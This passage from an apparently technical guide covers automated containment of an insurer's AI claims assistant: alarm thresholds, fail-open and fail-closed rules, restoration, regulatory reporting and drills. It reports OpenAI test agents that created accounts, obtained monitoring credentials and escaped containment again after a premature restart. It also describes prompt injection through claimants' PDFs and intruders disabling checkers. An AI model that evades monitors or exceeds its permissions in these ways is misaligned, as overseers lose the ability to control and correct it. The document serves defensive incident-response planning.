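With *L* = $50,000, a shutdown that costs $2,000 is worthwhile only if *p* is above 2,000/52,000, or 3.8%. Holding one call costs perhaps $5 of a reviewer's time, so it is worthwhile if *p* is above 5/50,005, or 0.01%.

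In the earlier example of 200,000 calls a day, a statistical detector raised about 202 alarms, of which 1.8 were real, or 0.9%. That is far above the threshold for a hold and well below the one for a shutdown:

| Response to every alarm | Loss prevented per day | Cost of false alarms per day | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold one call | $90,000 | $1,000 | $89,000 gained |
| Stop the system | $90,000 | $400,000 | $310,000 lost |

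So an alarm that is wrong 99 times out of 100 can still justify automatic action, provided the action causes little disruption. When two independent detectors both raised an alarm in that example, 45% of the alarms were real, which would justify a shutdown too.

These results depend heavily on *L*, which most organisations can only guess:

| Loss prevented | Threshold for a hold | Threshold for a shutdown |
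|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.99% | 80% |
| $5,000 | 0.10% | 29% |
| $50,000 | 0.01% | 3.8% |
| $500,000 | 0.001% | 0.4% |

If each real violation cost only $500, the detector's alarms wouldn't quite justify a hold. At $500,000 they would justify a shutdown, but stopping the system 200 times a day would make it nearly unusable. With stakes that high, it makes more sense to improve the detector, or to use a hold followed by a quick investigation.

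*L* also differs between actions. Suppose that holding the suspicious call prevents $40,000 of the $50,000 loss. A shutdown prevents only the remaining $10,000, at an extra cost of $1,995, so its threshold rises to 1,995/11,995, or about 17%. The paired detectors that shared some of their false alarms were right 7.5% of the time, which would justify a shutdown under the simple test but not under this higher threshold.

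The automatic decision applies only until a person takes over, so *L* and *C* should cover only that period. Nobody can take back a stolen file, so much of the loss from copying claims comes in the first minutes, while the cost of a stoppage builds up hour by hour. This favours acting automatically. With a reseller's 4-bit copy, a few more hours of slightly worse answers would probably do little harm, so the gateway could page someone instead.

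Official guidance is more cautious about automation than this arithmetic would suggest. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, the third revision of NIST's Special Publication 800-61, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) tell organisations only to "consider" automatic containment for some actions, such as halting an infected container, but fully recommend letting staff choose and carry out containment by hand. Their criteria for choosing an action include the type of incident and how long the measure will last, but no probability. Rao and colleagues list how to balance automated and human-checked monitoring among the field's open questions.

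### If the checker stops working

The gateway also needs a rule for whether to let calls through unchecked (fail open) or block them (fail closed) when its checks are unavailable. In the same example, two calls in 200,000 were violations, so a random unchecked call has a 0.001% chance of being a violation. Holding it would cost $5 and prevent an expected loss of 50 cents, so on these figures the gateway should fail open.

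That conclusion assumes the checker failed by accident. An intruder who can disable the checker will do so just before the attack, which makes violations more common during outages. Once they are more than ten times as common as at other times, failing closed is cheaper. Failing closed is also cheaper for calls with much more at stake. If a violation would cost $1 million, the expected loss from an unchecked call is $10.

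The insurer could therefore set a different rule for each tool. If the checker fails, `get_claim` could keep working for ten minutes, but only for the claim the handler has open, with the gateway logging each read for a later check. `check_cover` should stop at once because it sends data to another company. If the log fails too, `get_claim` should also stop, because nobody could later tell what the assistant had read.

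### Interrupted work and shutdowns on purpose

The claims assistant only reads and drafts, so stopping it halfway does little harm beyond leaving a letter unfinished. An assistant that could pay claims would be harder to stop safely. If the gateway blocks it after the bank has accepted a payment but before the assistant has recorded it, the assistant may pay the claimant again after the restart. The usual protection is to give each payment a unique number, so that the bank can refuse a repeat, and to log the intention before the payment and the result after it. Responders can then look for payments with a logged intention but no logged result. The gateway should let a payment in progress finish unless that payment caused the alarm.

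Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. After OpenAI began stopping its test runs on 19 July, responders had to shut down six workloads that the agents had created, disable 311 software repositories and remove 22 administrator accounts. One account that an agent created at 16:48 UTC lasted until 00:55 the next day, more than seven hours after the first runs stopped.

An attacker may also want to trigger a shutdown. Any claimant can send the insurer a PDF with a hidden instruction. If each one caused a $2,000 shutdown, ten files a day would cost the insurer $20,000 a day and the sender almost nothing. The alarms would be correct, since each file does contain an attack, but once the gateway has held the resulting call, a shutdown would prevent little further loss.

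The automatic response should therefore affect only what the sender controls, here the one claim. The gateway should reserve a full shutdown for evidence that an outsider can't produce by sending a document, such as a failed attestation check. A cap on automatic shutdowns, say one a day before a person has to decide, limits the disruption if an outsider can trigger them after all. But an attacker could use up the day's shutdown, so the less drastic responses must keep working after the cap is reached.

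### Keeping the controls out of the agent's reach

An agent that can change its monitor's settings could prevent its own containment, and the agents at OpenAI obtained credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI is now adding network controls that its workloads can't modify, with one layer around each sandbox and another around the whole cluster.

The claims assistant needs a simpler version of the same separation. The containment program should run on another machine under another account, and the assistant's account should not have permission to edit that program's rules, its logs or the list of people to page. The insurer can test this by trying each of those changes with the assistant's credentials.

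Short-lived credentials help if the control channel fails. If each token lasts ten minutes and only the containment program can renew it, the assistant loses its access within ten minutes of the last renewal, even if no stop command arrives. But a crash of the containment program also stops the assistant, so this is another form of failing closed.

If a language model judges whether an alarm is real, an instruction in a claimant's file may influence that model too. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that AI tools for analysing incidents can themselves become targets, and suggests running them in isolated environments. The model could reasonably be allowed to add a hold, but it shouldn't be able to release one that a fixed rule has imposed.

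### The handover record

Suppose the insurer has approved its stand-in model, and the hourly refusal probes on the main endpoint fail at 02:00 on a Sunday. The gateway switches to the stand-in at 02:02 and pages the duty manager, who has just woken up and needs a record that is easy to understand.

| Part of the record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Model | The names requested and returned; the provider's request numbers; the probes with their full answers; the hash of the loaded weights or an attestation report, if the host supplies one |
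| Tools and prompt | The approved definitions and the ones the servers offered, in full and with hashes; the hash of the system prompt |
| Data | The claims that went to the endpoint, the users and accounts involved, and all other destinations |
| Timeline | The last passed test, the first failed one, and each automatic action with its result, all in UTC |
| Unfinished work | Held calls and interrupted tasks |
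| Decision | The person in charge and a deputy, by name, with what each may approve |
| Restoration | The conditions for returning to the main model |

The Coalition for Secure AI advises making forensic copies, including copies of the model's weights, before containment. Only the host can copy the weights, so customers can rarely preserve the model itself. Customers who can't should keep the model's raw answers, because it usually won't produce the same answer again.

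Copying evidence first also gives an intruder more time. A host can avoid most of this conflict by disconnecting the machine from the network, then copying its memory and disks before shutting it down. The coalition's sample playbook for prompt injection is of little help here, because its steps for an attack through a user's message are to quarantine the session, alert the security team and log the incident, with no separate step for copying evidence.

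The timeline also determines which letters the insurer must review. The switch came two minutes after the failed test, but the swap may have begun much earlier. The earlier three-of-ten refusal test misses a swap affecting a quarter of the traffic 49% of the time, so such a swap would pass five tests in a row with probability 0.49⁵ ≈ 0.03. The insurer should therefore review letters going back past the fifth-last passed test, not just those since the last one.

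The named person matters because OpenAI's on-call staff had grounds to stop a run on 27 June but advised against doing so. In the coalition's example of dividing responsibility, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer does it, and the legal team advises. Nelson and colleagues only suggest considering an incident lead. OpenAI plans to specify who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve restoration. The insurer's duty manager should have the right to keep the system stopped without anyone's permission, but restarting it should need a second signature.

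### Conditions for restoring service

Nelson and colleagues recommend checking backups before using them, fixing the root causes before a system returns to production, and monitoring it afterwards. For the claims assistant, this could mean that the main model returns only when:

- the host has explained the swap and closed the way in;
- the endpoint passes the acceptance tests, and any hash or attestation report matches the baseline;
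- the insurer has replaced every credential that the intruder could have read;
- somebody has dealt with each held call and interrupted task;
- the person named in the record has signed the approval.

If the host never explains what happened, the insurer would have to either move permanently to another host or accept the risk in writing. Passing the tests shouldn't be enough on its own, since an intruder who still has access can restore the original weights for a day and swap them again later.

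In July, OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations too early. The rebuild had fixed only the known flaws, and agents got out through another. After the second round of containment, OpenAI required a separate decision before restarting each workload, including the lower-risk cyber evaluations. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and, as a precaution, began replacing secrets beyond those it knew the intruder had reached.

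### What the two guides cover

NIST's publication and the coalition's framework work best together. The NIST publication covers all computer systems and leaves out most of the procedure because, as Nelson and colleagues explain, the details now change too often and vary too much for one fixed document. Their definition of an incident includes violations of an organisation's own security policies. If the insurer makes its approved baseline part of such a policy, even an accidental model swap can count as an incident.

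The coalition's framework applies the NIST approach to AI. It tells organisations to log the name and version of each model, partly to detect unauthorised swaps, and to record every tool call. It includes playbooks in CACAO, a standard format for response procedures that software can execute, but none of the six samples covers a swapped model or an altered tool definition. The prompt-injection sample also uses a "decision" step, which is missing from the framework's own list of CACAO step types, so the insurer should treat that sample as an illustration rather than install it.

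Both documents are voluntary for private companies, and neither includes an experiment testing whether organisations that follow it contain AI incidents faster. Their advice is plausible and draws on long experience with ordinary computer security, but this is weaker evidence than measured results.

### Reporting duties in December 2026

Most reporting laws apply to the consequences of an incident rather than to the boundary violation. A swapped model that exposed no personal data and disrupted nothing important may not create a legal duty to report, though a contract may still require notice.

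In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) still has no final rule. In July, SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) gave the planned deadlines as 72 hours for substantial incidents and 24 hours for ransom payments. The rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). The coalition's framework mentions the law's strict timelines without noting that the rule is not final, so a reader could easily think they already apply. All 50 states have their own breach notification laws, and the federal law HIPAA covers health data.

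The European Union has postponed part of its AI Act through an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). Those for AI in products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review.

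The date from which providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents is less clear. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act. The reporting duty, Article 73, is in a later chapter, but the rules that define a high-risk system are in the delayed part. A provider could argue that it has nothing to report until those rules apply, but should take legal advice before relying on that argument.

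The National Law Review notes that the duties for general-purpose models, including reporting for the largest ones, were not postponed. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the EU's AI Office will receive serious incident reports for the systems it supervises, including those built by the same company as the underlying model.

For a European insurer, older laws probably matter more. As adopted, the data protection law GDPR requires an organisation to notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Under DORA, which covers financial firms, the original technical rules require a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the firm became aware of it. The handover record should therefore show when the alarm went off and when a person confirmed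 it, since a regulator may ask which of the two times the deadline runs from.

More than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, have also proposed an industry scheme under which participants would disclose certain incidents with AI agents and preserve detailed records (Axios, *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, 2026). The scheme would fill a gap because it covers what the agent did, not only whose data leaked. It was still a proposal in August.

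### Drills and measured response times

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends discussion exercises every quarter and practical drills that test containment and measure response times, but it publishes no results from either. The best measurements come from the OpenAI incident, and they describe one company dealing with an unfamiliar problem. OpenAI has new 30-minute limits and Hugging Face has a faster paging procedure, but neither company's report includes a timed test of them.

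The insurer can produce its own figures at low cost by running drills. It could route a test copy of the assistant to a model with its refusals removed, add a harmless parameter to a test tool, or read a decoy claim, and it could run some of these drills at weekends without warning staff. It should measure the time until each containment step takes effect, because a revoked token may keep working until every service has received the update. It should also practise the return to normal service, because OpenAI's first attempt at containment failed at that stage. Even if 20 drills all succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/20, or 15%, at 95% confidence.
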